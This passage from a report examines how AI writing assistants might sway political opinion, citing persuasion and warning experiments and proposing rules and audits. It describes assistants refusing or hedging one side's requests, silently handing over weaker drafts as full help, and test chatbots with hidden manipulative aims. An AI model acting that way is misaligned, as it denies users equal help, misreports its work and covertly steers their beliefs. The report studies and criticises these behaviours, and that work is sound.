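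The experiments mostly report *e* in standard deviations, which need converting to the share of voters who change sides. If opinions follow a bell curve and voters are evenly divided, a small shift of *d* standard deviations moves a fraction of about 0.4 × *d* of them across the middle. This rule predicts a change of 1.4 percentage points for the hidden instruction about UBI and 14 points for the open conversation. Velez and colleagues found changes of 1 and 21 points, so the rule gives the right order of magnitude.

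The table applies the formula to an imaginary state with seven million voters, half of whom use an assistant. Both cases assume that every assistant leans the same way.

| Step | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who use an assistant (*N*) | 3.5 million | 3.5 million |
| Share who use it on the issue (*u*) | 2% | 30% |
| Shift in opinion for each of them | 0.057 SD | 0.168 SD |
| Share whose vote would change (*e*) | 2.3% | 6.7% |
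| Share of the effect left on election day (*p*) | 16% | 60% |
| Votes changed | about 260 | about 42,000 |

The low case counts only people who want help arguing for their side. Its 2 percent is a guess, since nobody has measured that share. This case uses the effect of a passing mention of UBI and the fading seen after about nine weeks. The high case counts everyone who wants political information. Its 30 percent comes from the poll in which 15 percent of registered voters planned to ask a chatbot, and it assumes they are all among the half who use one. This case uses the effect and the three-week fading from the social media experiment.

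The high figure is about 160 times the low one. Most of that gap comes from *u*, which differs by a factor of 15. The effect on each person differs by a factor of three, and the fading by a factor of about four. A good survey of what people ask assistants to write would therefore narrow the range more than another experiment on persuasion.

All the effects in the table come from assistants that supplied one-sided arguments, not from uneven help with writing. They may be too high for a flat refusal, which supplies no arguments, or too low for someone who works on a slanted draft for an hour. The formula also leaves out any effect on readers of the finished articles.

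### Twenty thousand people in Pennsylvania

Naaman, one of the researchers who studied co-writing, told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". If 20,000 people switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by 40,000 votes, because each of them takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other. In a state with seven million voters, that is 0.57 percentage points, which is enough to flip a very close election but not most others.

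It is harder to say whether an assistant could move that many people. The high case of 42,000 votes is well above 20,000, but it relies on what voters in May said they planned to do. In October, Pew found that 15 percent of chatbot users were actually using chatbots for election information, and that figure lowers the estimate to 21,000. The estimate would fall much further if effects are smaller outside experiments. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a persuasive video's effect in their survey would carry over to real advertisements on YouTube. The median answer was 14 percent, with guesses from 1 to 60 percent. Applying 14 percent here would leave about 3,000 votes. That discount may be too severe for an answer that somebody requested, since it was estimated for advertisements, which people often ignore.

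The hidden UBI instruction changed the hypothetical vote by 1 percentage point, so even if the effect did not fade, shifting 20,000 votes would require two million voters to use the slanted assistant for eight weeks. Open conversations, at 21 points each, would require only about 95,000 voters, again assuming no fading. But few people volunteer for such conversations. When Chen and colleagues advertised through Meta, Facebook's parent company, offering people $1 to talk to a chatbot, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 of them sent at least two messages. At that rate, a campaign would have to reach nearly 11 million people, more than the state has voters, to get 95,000 conversations.

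An assistant that people already use doesn't have this recruitment problem, but its users still have to raise the subject. A choice between two well-known candidates is also probably harder to influence than an opinion about basic income. A local referendum that gets little news coverage may be more vulnerable, because voters know less about it and fewer votes decide it.

### When slants add up and when they cancel

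Both estimates assumed that all assistants lean the same way. If half the users had an assistant that leaned left and the other half had one that leaned equally far right, many people might change their minds without changing the result of the vote.

A few assistants serve most users, which limits how much cancelling can happen. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits* gives Pew's figures for the share of American adults who have used each one: 44 percent for ChatGPT, 24 for Gemini, 17 for Microsoft Copilot and 14 for Meta AI. These happen to add up to 99 percent, so they can serve as rough market shares. Suppose each assistant leans equally far, but in a direction that is random and unrelated to the others. The typical size of the combined slant, as a fraction of one assistant's slant, is

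√(0.44² + 0.24² + 0.17² + 0.14²) ≈ 0.55

If four AI assistants each had a random lean, their slants would partly cancel across the population, but more than half of the slant would typically remain. With a hundred equally popular human ghostwriters, each with a random lean, only a tenth would remain. If all four assistants lean the same way, none of the slant cancels out.

In 2024, AI models mostly leaned the same way, at least on the US presidential race. Potter and colleagues had 18 models each cast 100 simulated votes. Sixteen chose Biden every time, and the other two chose him 74 and 84 times. The researchers found signs that this lean came partly from the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Before that training, one version of Mistral's Mixtral chose Trump 53 times and Biden 47 times, and afterwards it chose Biden every time. Companies that use similar text and training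 methods may end up with similar slants without coordinating.

A simulated vote doesn't measure help, however, and newer assistants differ more in how they treat users. On abortion, the six systems that Timoneda tested in 2026 ranged from one that answered almost everyone to one that never took a position, and Grok accommodated only conservatives. Because of such differences, the assistants' effects are likely to partly cancel out. A slant can also reverse when a company releases a new version, which limits its effect over several years but not in the weeks before a vote.

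How much the effects cancel out also depends on who uses which assistant. Potter and colleagues calculated that Biden's lead would have grown by 7.2 percentage points instead of 3.9 if his supporters and neutral voters had all talked to Llama 3, the most pro-Biden of their three models, and Trump's supporters had all talked to GPT-4, the least pro-Biden. Neutral voters moved further when the model was more openly on Biden's side, while Trump's supporters responded better to a milder tone.

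An assistant's slants on different issues cancel out only in some cases. For example, it might give weaker help to opponents of rent control, which hurts the right, and to opponents of lower taxes, which hurts the left. The two slants could roughly offset each other in a general election, but in a referendum on rent control, the slant on taxes would make no difference.

Comparing assistants can protect people from a slant that only one assistant has. The four usage figures add up to about twice the 49 percent of adults who use any chatbot, so a typical user has tried about two. But if both assistants hedge on articles against rent control, Tom will take the second outline as confirmation that the first was fair.

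## Whether warnings and interface design protect users

If Tom can't discover a slant by comparing assistants, someone could tell him about it, but the evidence on whether that would help is contradictory. When Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues warned people that their writing assistant was biased, the warning didn't reduce the shift in their opinions. But when people talked to a chatbot trying to persuade them, a short warning cut the change in their attitudes by about half.

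### A warning before the conversation

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants gave their opinion, held at least three exchanges with a model instructed to change it, and gave their opinion again. Before the conversation, some participants, chosen at random, read a general warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

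In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed denser housing with GPT-4.1. The outcome measure combined four opinion questions with a choice of which of two housing charities should receive $100. The warning reduced movement towards the model's side by 1.81 points on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political topics, such as the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced the change by 3.23 points, though the confidence interval just included zero. The reduction was almost the same (3.50 points) in another group that was also told which side the model would argue for.

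Across both experiments, the warnings cut attitude change by 48.1 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 36.8 to 59.5. General trust in AI fell by only 0.83 points on a 100-point scale, which could have been due to chance. People apparently became warier of the conversation without losing trust in AI altogether.

The estimate that warnings removed about half of the effect is less certain than its interval suggests. When Orchinik and Rand averaged the effects in points instead of percentages, which weights the topics differently, the warnings removed 2.06 of the 8.42 points that people moved on average without a warning, or about a quarter. Both figures may understate the share of real persuasion that the warnings stopped. The model nearly always argued against the person's first answer, and extreme answers tend to drift back towards the middle anyway. Some of the measured movement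 may have been this drift, which a warning can't prevent.

### What the warning says

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who each held a belief that most academic economists reject. One of the six beliefs was that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. GPT-4.1, instructed to stay truthful, had three exchanges with each person to try to persuade them of the economists' view.

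Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale among people who saw no warning. It fell by 0.93 points among people who had first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. It fell by 0.86 points in a third group, who also read about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34.4 percent abandoned it without a warning and 22.1 percent did after the strongest warning.

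A fourth group read a milder notice, which said that AI systems may be biased despite their developers' efforts and are best treated as helpful tools. It had almost no effect, and DiGiuseppe and Robison's figures rule out a reduction of more than about 17 percent. The general warning in the housing experiment worked much better against the same model, so the wording probably matters, although the topics also differed.

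Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested notices like those required by the EU's AI Act, which since August 2026 has obliged companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. A prominent "AI-generated" label made no difference, probably because at least 98 percent of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. Another group saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its aim. Their attitudes shifted by 6.3 points out of 100, compared with 12.6 among people who saw no notice.

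| What people read | Experiment | Reduction in attitude change |
|---|---|---|
| This is an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | None |
| AI may be biased despite its developers' efforts | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 2% (not significant) |
| ChatGPT's training data lean against your party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 23% |
| The same, plus its chief executive's politics | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 28% |
| AI can be prompted to persuade and may show one side | Orchinik and Rand | 46% |
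| This chatbot's position, method and instruction to hide its aim | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 50% |

The effective messages gave people a reason to think the chatbot might be working against them. People who saw the chatbot's instructions reported thinking of more counterarguments, and those who read the strongest partisan warning wrote longer, more argumentative replies.

People can argue back more without judging better. GPT-4.1's arguments supported a view that most economists accept, and the partisan warnings left more people with the mistaken belief. The warnings also slightly lowered general trust in AI, by 0.10 SD for the strongest version. A politician could use similar warnings to stop supporters from listening to accurate information.

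### Why writing may be different

The warnings in the co-writing experiment may have failed because people who accept a sentence suggested as they type make it part of their own essay, which leaves them nobody to argue with. People talking to a chatbot can treat its claims as another party's argument and answer them.

Warnings also failed in a writing task, which gives the idea some support. Röttger and colleagues showed 669 writers pop-up disclaimers before the writers edited an AI-written paragraph and again before they chose between it and their own. Some disclaimers said that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme, which most writers say they don't want. The disclaimers had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI's text or preferred it. But the study measured which text people accepted, not what they believed, and the disclaimers described a side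 effect of using AI rather than an attempt to persuade.

In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), a study of 176 people, AI suggestions lowered writers' sense of ownership of their text by about 0.85 to 1 point on a seven-point scale, even though the suggestions appeared only on request.

The timing of the warning may matter too. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people might need a warning alongside biased suggestions as they appear. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested warnings during chatbot conversations. Their 488 participants sought advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful aim, such as steering them towards risky investments. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of them saw a notice that it could be manipulative, followed by tags on individual replies that they could open for an explanation. The warned participants' beliefs moved 3.3 points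 out of 100 towards the chatbot's aim, compared with 15.3 for the others.

No group in that experiment received the same information only at the start, so the reduction could have come from the detail rather than the timing. Telling people afterwards seems to do little. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), shoppers chose a book and then learned which products were sponsored, which made them 1.2 to 5.2 percentage points less likely to keep it. But late timing can't explain why a warning before writing failed when a warning before a conversation worked.

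The content of the co-writing warning might explain why it didn't work. Naaman told Scientific American that the researchers urged people to be careful because the AI would be biased. That is blunter than the mild notice that failed with GPT-4.1, but it doesn't necessarily suggest anyone is trying to change the reader's mind. A person can accept that an assistant is biased and still think a particular sentence is reasonable.

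The choice of model is a less likely explanation. Warnings failed in co-writing with GPT-4, but they worked in conversations with its successor, GPT-4.1, and with newer models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

The co-writing experiment may also have been too small to detect a benefit from the warning. Suppose its 1,097 participants fell into four equal groups, and the assistant shifted opinions by 0.36 SD, roughly the figure for the earlier experiment on standardised testing. A simple comparison of the warned and unwarned groups would then have had a 56 percent chance of detecting the difference if the warning halved that shift, and a 22 percent chance if it cut the shift by 28 percent. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions, which the researchers knew, would raise those chances to about 84 and 38 percent if earlier and later opinions had a correlation of 0.7. The result is fair evidence against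 a benefit as large as the one Orchinik and Rand found, but weak evidence against a smaller one.

Two experiments that randomly varied what people read show that a warning's content matters in conversation. No study has given the same warning to people who write and people who converse, so the existing data can't separate the effect of writing from the effects of the warning's content and the size of the study. Warnings probably work less well when people write, since they failed twice there and succeeded several times in conversation, but a blunter warning might still help writers.

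### Warning people about help they didn't get

All these warnings encourage users to discount what an assistant tells them. Discounting his outline won't help Tom finish his article, because the assistant gave him too little.

Tom also can't tell whether a general warning applies to him. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of chatbots that adapt to users' bodily signals, points out that a disclosure can draw attention to a tactic without revealing when or how it shaped a particular reply. The problem is worse with uneven help, because Tom never sees Ruth's draft. According to *Playing with the dials of belief*, outside experts also have limited insight into how providers configure their assistants or how often they change the settings.

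A warning about unequal treatment could lead users to suspect it wrongly. In the invented test of 200 pairs of housing requests, the assistant refused 28 requests from side B, which wanted less regulation, and 16 from side A. In 12 pairs it refused both sides. If a warning led everyone who was refused to suspect unequal treatment, 16 of the 28 people on side B would be right, but only 4 of the 16 on side A. The other 24 would be wrong, because the assistant also refused their opponents. Explaining each refusal wouldn't settle whether the treatment was unequal, since the reason a model gives may not be the real one.

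Showing users how the assistant responds to the opposite side would be more useful. An assistant could have a button that sends the same request with the side reversed. Tom would then see a finished draft for rent control next to his outline. No trial has tested this idea, and one comparison could easily mislead him, since replies vary even when the side stays the same.

### Asking for the writer's view first

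A writing tool could require people to write down their own view before it offers any text. In their main study, Röttger and colleagues had 1,501 people rate their agreement with a proposition, list their reasons and write a full paragraph before seeing the AI's version. The participants still preferred the AI's paragraph 63 percent of the time and edited it only 23 percent of the time.

The amount of the writer's own text that the model received did make a difference. The researchers varied this amount at random and measured how far the AI's version changed readers' impressions of the writer, averaged over 20 traits on 100-point scales. The change was 10.5 points when the model received only the agreement rating, 10.2 when it received the list of reasons, 6.0 when it improved the writer's full paragraph, and 4.8 when it rewrote that paragraph. If Ruth drafts her article and asks for improvements,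 readers should therefore get a more accurate impression of her than if she just tells the assistant which side she is on.

That result concerns readers' impressions, and the study didn't test whether writing first protects the writer's own beliefs. Stating an opinion in a survey beforehand isn't enough protection, since participants in the second co-writing experiment had done so weeks earlier and their opinions still shifted.

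### Moving suggestions or adding more of them

*Reactive Writers* proposes but does not test a design in which editors show suggestions at the cursor only when the writer's direction is already clear. Suggestions that might change the topic or stance would go in a sidebar, where writers could consult them deliberately.

In a pilot for their chatbot with warning tags, Smith and colleagues gave 12 people a permanent side panel that listed every manipulative tactic. Hardly anyone used it, and the researchers removed it. Writers might ignore a sidebar of suggestions too, in which case the assistant would influence them less but also help them less.

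The editor would also have to recognise which suggestions carry a stance, which could be difficult, judging by the related task of spotting manipulation. When two researchers labelled 100 chatbot replies for manipulation, their agreement with each other was only 0.35 to 0.49 out of 1, and a language model's agreement with them was 0.01 to 0.11. The tags in the experiment worked because the chatbot had to write down its tactic before each reply and the interface could take the tags from that plan, which a real assistant with an accidental slant would not have.

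*Reactive Writers* also suggests offering several alternatives, with cues showing how each would change the text. This proposal is also untested. A single polished sentence can seem like the obvious way to continue, and offering three makes it clearer that the writer has a decision to make. But three suggestions from one model may all take the same side, for example by favouring rent control.

In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) propose showing several characters with different perspectives side by side. One could argue for rent control and another against it, so the user wouldn't have to know which view was missing. But the same model would typically produce all the characters, so if it writes weaker arguments against rent control, the character who opposes rent control will be weaker too. Ghosh and colleagues call for studies with real users, because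 most work on AI systems that represent several viewpoints relies on automated scores or expert ratings.

Showing users answers from two companies' models would protect them better if the models' faults were unrelated. Suppose each model gives a user a hedged outline 30 percent of the time. If the models hedge independently, both outlines are hedged only 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If they always hedge on the same requests, the figure is still 30 percent. The voting website Chatbot Arena shows that displaying two answers side by side is practical, but its votes don't measure whether seeing both changed anyone's opinion.

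Another option is to show writers how much they have borrowed from the AI. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* tested a live display of how similar a person's text was to the AI's suggestion. People who thought aloud while using it said it helped them decide when to paraphrase and how much they wanted the AI to shape their text. The study was small and looked at how people used the display, without measuring their opinions. Paraphrasing could also lower the similarity score without changing the assistant's argument.

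Changing the model's output may work better than asking users to be vigilant. Röttger and colleagues tried to stop AI assistance from making writers' opinions seem more extreme. A 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's position had no significant effect. Generating several drafts and using a reward model to select a less distorted one reduced the problem, but writers were less willing to accept the result.

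## Rules of conduct that would limit the influence

A developer can change what its assistant writes for every user at once, without relying on them to be vigilant. Several developers already publish rules for their models, and some of those rules apply directly to the drafts that Ruth and Tom received.

### OpenAI's rules for GPT

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, which is the foundation, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Faithfulness and human agency both favour a full draft for Tom, who stated his intent in one sentence and needs an article to act on it.

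OpenAI also wants the model to approach questions objectively by default. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model can take a side when asked. It shouldn't assume a user wants this just because agreement would please them. If Ruth complains about her rent and then asks, "Should the city limit rents?", GPT should answer her as it would anyone else. If she asks for an article in favour of a limit, it should write one.

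Some of these rules are easier to override than others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, explains that users can override some principles only with an explicit instruction, while context alone can override the weaker ones, called guidelines. Companies that build products on GPT can change its defaults too. In the previous version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) gave these companies broad latitude because it trusted that those that restricted their users too much would lose out to competitors. A landlords' association could therefore offer an assistant that argues only against rent control. Customers might leave a product that openly refuses a request like Ruth's, but they won't leave over a weak outline if they don't realise it is weak.

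The previous version also has a rule that works like a paired test. For example, a user asks the model to score a proof of Pythagoras' theorem by a student called Mike, then submits the same proof under the name Maria. If Mike got 5 out of 5, giving Maria 4.5 violates the rule. Neither users nor developers can switch this rule off. It mainly covers demographic details and protected traits, but it includes the broader principle that the model should apply the same reasoning and standards to similar situations. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

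Ruth and Tom are a more difficult case for that principle, because an article for rent control and an article against it can't be identical the way two copies of a proof are. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Spec is that many of its added examples have obvious answers, so they teach the model little about difficult cases.

### What other developers have written

Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution. The two companies ask for similar things on political help, although Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who has to serve people on all sides. Anthropic wants Claude to use neutral terms, give balanced information on contested questions and generally keep its own opinions on divisive issues to itself.

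Anthropic also wants Claude to be able to make the strongest case for positions it doesn't hold, in terms that people who hold them would recognise as their own. Other opponents of rent control can judge whether Tom's article meets that standard. If Claude declines part of a task, it should say so and not pass off weaker work as its best. Anthropic wants Claude to protect users' independent thinking partly because Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

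Written rules don't guarantee that an assistant will follow them. In Timoneda's abortion conversations, Claude answered strong conservatives much more often than it answered anyone else, and GPT-5.5 moved towards the view of whoever was asking.

Other companies have published less. Meta said when it released Llama 4 that it wanted the model to be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in 2025, which lets outsiders read some of what shapes its answers, but not its training. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page draft meant to guide Microsoft's models from 2027, which focuses on keeping humans in control of superintelligence. As Timoneda points out, whoever controls an assistant's political behaviour can change it without notice, and nobody outside the company currently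 checks its political content.

### What the law covers

A US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Under the order, a neutral model is a nonpartisan tool whose developer has not intentionally built partisan judgements into its answers, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to write these principles into their contracts.

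The order wouldn't have got Tom his article. It applies to models the government buys, so it could help him only if a company used the same model for the public and corrected both versions at once. It also targets intentional bias, while preference training may produce a lean that nobody intended. Because the order's main example of an ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion, suppliers have more reason to look for a lean to the left than to the right.

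Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

Tom's outline probably meets none of these conditions. It isn't a technique aimed at him, it leaves him able to make up his own mind, and few people would call an unwritten letter to the editor significant harm. A company that secretly instructed its assistant to weaken one side's articles before a referendum would come much closer to meeting them. A regulator could rely on the company's aim instead of proving that anyone's behaviour had changed, but it would still have to show that significant harm was likely. The small effects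 in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues suggest that this could be difficult.

Neither law requires comparable help for comparable requests, so any protection Tom has comes from rules that companies choose to adopt. Six such rules are worth considering. Each acts at a different point between the assistant's reply and public opinion in the city, and each has a drawback.

### Equal help for opposite requests

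The most direct rule is that an assistant should help as fully with an article against rent control as with one in favour of it. If it does, no difference in help remains to affect what users on either side write or believe. Outsiders can check this with paired prompts, provided they compare the quality of the drafts as well as the number of refusals.

A developer could satisfy the rule in the wrong way, by giving Ruth a hedged outline too. To catch this, a tester needs a third, uncontroversial request, such as an article in favour of longer library hours. Suppose readers score the library article 8 out of 10, Ruth's article 8 and Tom's 5. The gap between the two sides is 3 points. If the developer lowers Ruth's score to 5, the gap disappears, but both articles now fall 3 points short of what the assistant can manage. If the developer raises Tom's score to 8 instead, both the gap and the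 shortfall disappear. A developer should therefore report the shortfall as well as the gap.

The rule also works better for questions with two sides than for questions with more. A third resident might want a rent limit only for tenants over 65, and a fourth might want the city to give tenants vouchers instead. Neither position has an obvious opposite to compare it with. Training a model on pairs of opposing requests may not help such residents, and could even make the model slower to interpret their requests.

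### The same help whatever politics the user has revealed

An assistant can pass every paired test in a fresh conversation and still treat users differently once it knows something about them. A rule against this would stop it from writing better articles for people on one side, or for all users when they argue for the side they already support. The second difference matters mainly because of its effect on polarisation.

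Checking compliance with this rule requires an audit in which scripted users with randomly assigned politics ask for an article. Timoneda designed the audit so that any developer could run it on its own systems.

Such rules would make the assistant somewhat less personalised. A model can't just ignore hints. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz observes that the rules in an earlier version of the spec only work if the model also follows implicit requests. The October 2026 version has a new section on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should adjust to such information without overgeneralising and, where possible, work it in silently or naturally.

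Suppose Tom has mentioned that he spent thirty years as a builder. Drawing on this would make the article better, and Tom would be annoyed if the assistant left it out. The rule would allow the assistant to use his experience, but not to write a more cautious article because builders tend to vote a certain way or because Tom has said how he votes.

In practice the two are hard to separate, because someone's job, church or neighbourhood is a clue to their politics. A model can therefore treat conservatives differently without explicitly guessing who is conservative. A tester would have to assign these personal details at random as well. If the model uses them without mentioning it, Tom is even less likely to notice that his old job changed more than the examples in his article.

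### Declining openly

An assistant that won't write the article should say so, and not hand over an outline as if that were what Tom had asked for. This rule doesn't make the help more equal, but Tom learns that he needs to write the piece himself or go elsewhere. In the invented consultation, refusals didn't change the balance of comments when everyone who was refused got help from another assistant.

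OpenAI's 2025 Spec had a version of this rule. If the model can't follow an instruction, it should be explicit about this and then do the rest of the task where possible. In one example, a developer has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. The model should mention that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometres, because giving kilometres without comment would mislead the user.

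The Spec makes an exception for instructions that a developer has marked confidential, which the model may apply without telling the user. That makes sense for a company's refund policy. But a developer that wanted its assistant to write weak articles for one side could also mark that instruction confidential, and this particular rule wouldn't prevent it.

To check whether an assistant declines openly, a tester would collect the pairs in which one draft was clearly weaker and count how many of the weaker drafts came with a note explaining what was missing. If 6 out of 30 did, the disclosure rate would be 20 percent.

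Following this rule may displease users, since they dislike open refusals more than vague answers. An assistant can soften this by giving Tom the outline and telling him plainly that it is only an outline. A more serious limit is that the rule works only when the assistant decides to hold back. Preference training may have produced a model that writes thin articles on one side of an issue without detecting that they are weak, which leaves it with nothing to disclose.

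### Adding no stance that the user didn't ask for

When a user asks an assistant only to correct the grammar in a post, or types half a sentence and waits for a suggestion, the assistant shouldn't change the user's argument. This rule keeps unrequested views out of the text, and so removes one way the user might come to believe them.

To check editing, a tester can submit posts whose position is known and ask readers to rate the position of the original and edited versions without knowing which is which. To check inline suggestions, a tester can record what the assistant proposes after neutral openings. If it completes "Rent control would" 100 times and 70 completions are in favour, 10 against and 20 neutral, the suggestions clearly lean in favour. A split of 45 in favour, 45 against and 10 neutral would also break the rule, because most writers would still see a slanted sentence, even though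 the slants balance overall.

Almost any useful ending to that sentence takes a side. To avoid this, the tool would have to stay silent until the writer had indicated a position, so it would be least helpful when people don't know what to write, which is when they most want help. Once the writer has taken a position, following it is ordinary assistance, though it may also make the writer more certain.

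Correcting a false statistic isn't adding a stance, as long as the assistant corrects false statistics on both sides.

### Offering the other side's arguments

If Ruth asks for the best case against her article, the assistant should give it to her in full, and few people would object to that. It is harder to decide whether the assistant should offer opposing arguments when she hasn't asked.

OpenAI's Spec, as quoted by Mowshowitz, allows a model to mention overlooked consequences or suggest a pause when a user might later regret sending an angry email. But the model shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. In OpenAI's view, a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency and risks paternalism.

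A rule that the assistant offer opposing arguments acts on what users believe more than on what they write. If writing with slanted suggestions shifts people's opinions by making one side's arguments come to mind more easily, then seeing the other side's arguments should reduce the shift. Placement matters a great deal, because objections inside Tom's article would weaken it. The assistant can instead add a single line after the finished draft offering to list the main objections, which leaves the article unchanged and lets him decide whether to read them.

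An assistant can avoid becoming tiresome by raising unsolicited objections only when the stakes are high, but somebody has to judge the stakes. A model might treat an article against rent control as a threat to vulnerable tenants and an article in favour as harmless, and so lecture only the user who asked for the first. The decision to object should therefore depend on the topic, whichever side the user is arguing. A tester can check this by giving the model pairs of requests that argue opposite sides of a topic and counting the unsolicited objections to each side.

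### Publishing the results for every release

Publishing one-sided refusal rates gives the developer a reason to correct a bias, though it doesn't change any reply by itself. It also lets outsiders see when a new version behaves differently, as happened between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3.

If a company published only its rate of one-sided refusals, it could easily lower that rate by refusing both sides or by replacing refusals with thin drafts. Each report would therefore need to state how often the assistant refused exactly one side in a pair of opposing requests, which side it refused, how often it refused both, and how much the drafts differed in quality when it refused neither.

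The test also has to be large enough to detect a modest change, and the 200 pairs in the invented housing test would be too few. If the true one-sided refusal rate fell from 10 to 8 percent between releases, the developer would need about 3,200 newly drawn pairs in each test for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. That is 6,400 requests per release, a small number for a company that answers millions of people every day.

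A harder problem is that companies could train their models on the published prompts. A model trained on those 3,200 pairs could treat them evenly and remain uneven elsewhere. An outside body could withhold some of the prompts and change them from time to time, although users and journalists would then have to trust its choice of topics. Companies would also be giving their critics a number to quote, and the companies that measured most carefully would probably have the most unevenness to report.

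### Equal help and unequal facts

Critics of even-handedness often object that it creates false balance by treating well-supported and poorly supported claims as equals. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a forum discussion of the Spec's first version, a commenter called the presentation of both sides well-intentioned but crude. The commenter proposed that the model instead separate empirical claims from value judgements and point out where a disagreement is really about values.

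That distinction applies to rent control. Whether rent limits lead to more affordable housing is an empirical question, and most academic economists think they don't. But economists have no special authority on whether protecting current tenants is worth some loss of new building, which is a question of values. The assistant can write Ruth a forceful article about security and fairness, and tell her that there is only weak evidence for claiming that rent control increases supply. It should give Tom the same warning if he wants to claim that a rent limit has never helped anyone stay in their home.

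Equal help therefore means equal effort and one standard of accuracy. This still requires judgement because, as Timoneda notes, anyone who writes rules for political answers has to decide which questions have a right answer and which are matters of opinion. A company can get that wrong, and people on the losing side will suspect it did so on purpose.

### Equal help and unequal harm

No sensible rule would require an assistant to help with every request, however dangerous, but a developer can define the harm without mentioning which side a request supports. An assistant that declines to write an article urging tenants to occupy an empty building illegally should also decline one urging landlords to change the locks on tenants illegally. If it declines only the first, it isn't consistently applying a rule against encouraging people to break the law.

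A more ambitious alternative would be for the assistant to help whichever side is better for the city. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* rejects this for the company's own models, because training them to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society would mean adjudicating morality at a very broad level. The drawback of OpenAI's approach is that assistants will write good articles for bad policies. People who are confident that rent control is a disaster, or that opposing it is cruel, may object to this, but they would probably object more to an assistant that chose sides according to the views of a company that disagreed with them.

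### Refusing everybody

An assistant could also avoid favouritism by declining all political writing, but this would favour people who write well without help.

Suppose 1,000 supporters and 1,000 opponents of rent control want to comment on the city's plan. Without help, 70 percent of the supporters and 30 percent of the opponents would finish a comment. The supporters' rate is higher because many of them belong to a tenants' union and are used to writing to officials. With an assistant's help, 80 percent of either group would finish.

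| What the assistant does | Comments from supporters | Comments from opponents | Supporters' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everyone | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Helps everyone | 800 | 800 | 50% |

If a property company's press office backed the opponents, they would have the advantage instead. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* endorses letting people explore, debate and create with AI without arbitrary restrictions. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, that version of the Model Spec stated that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda".

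The table doesn't settle the matter, because an official might prefer to hear mostly from people who cared enough to write without help, and the 70 percent could reflect how strongly the supporters feel as well as how well they write. When an assistant makes comments easy to write, an official can learn less about the author from each one. One company's refusal also achieves little if its users can get the same article from another company.

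### More one-sided text

Helping everyone increases the amount of advocacy. In the original consultation example, where half the people on each side would finish a comment unaided, residents would send 1,000 comments without an assistant and 1,600 with one. Each side would still send half the comments, but officials would have 600 more to read, and these may contain little that is new if the assistant supplies the same few arguments each time.

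Helping both sides equally could also push people further apart. People tend to move towards the position they argue for, as the students in the tuition experiment did. If writing for one's own side has any similar effect, an assistant that gets more people on both sides to write will leave both groups somewhat more convinced.

This objection can't be answered completely. A city can deal with the volume of comments by asking structured questions or limiting comment length, and an assistant may reduce some of the hardening of users' views by offering the other side's arguments. But the rules considered here limit how far an assistant tilts a debate, so they won't satisfy people who think there is already too much advocacy.

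### Who judges whether the drafts are equal

Comparing drafts requires judges, and a judge who supports rent control may sincerely find Ruth's article better argued. Language models have the same problem, since a model that writes weaker articles for one side may also be a poor judge of those articles.

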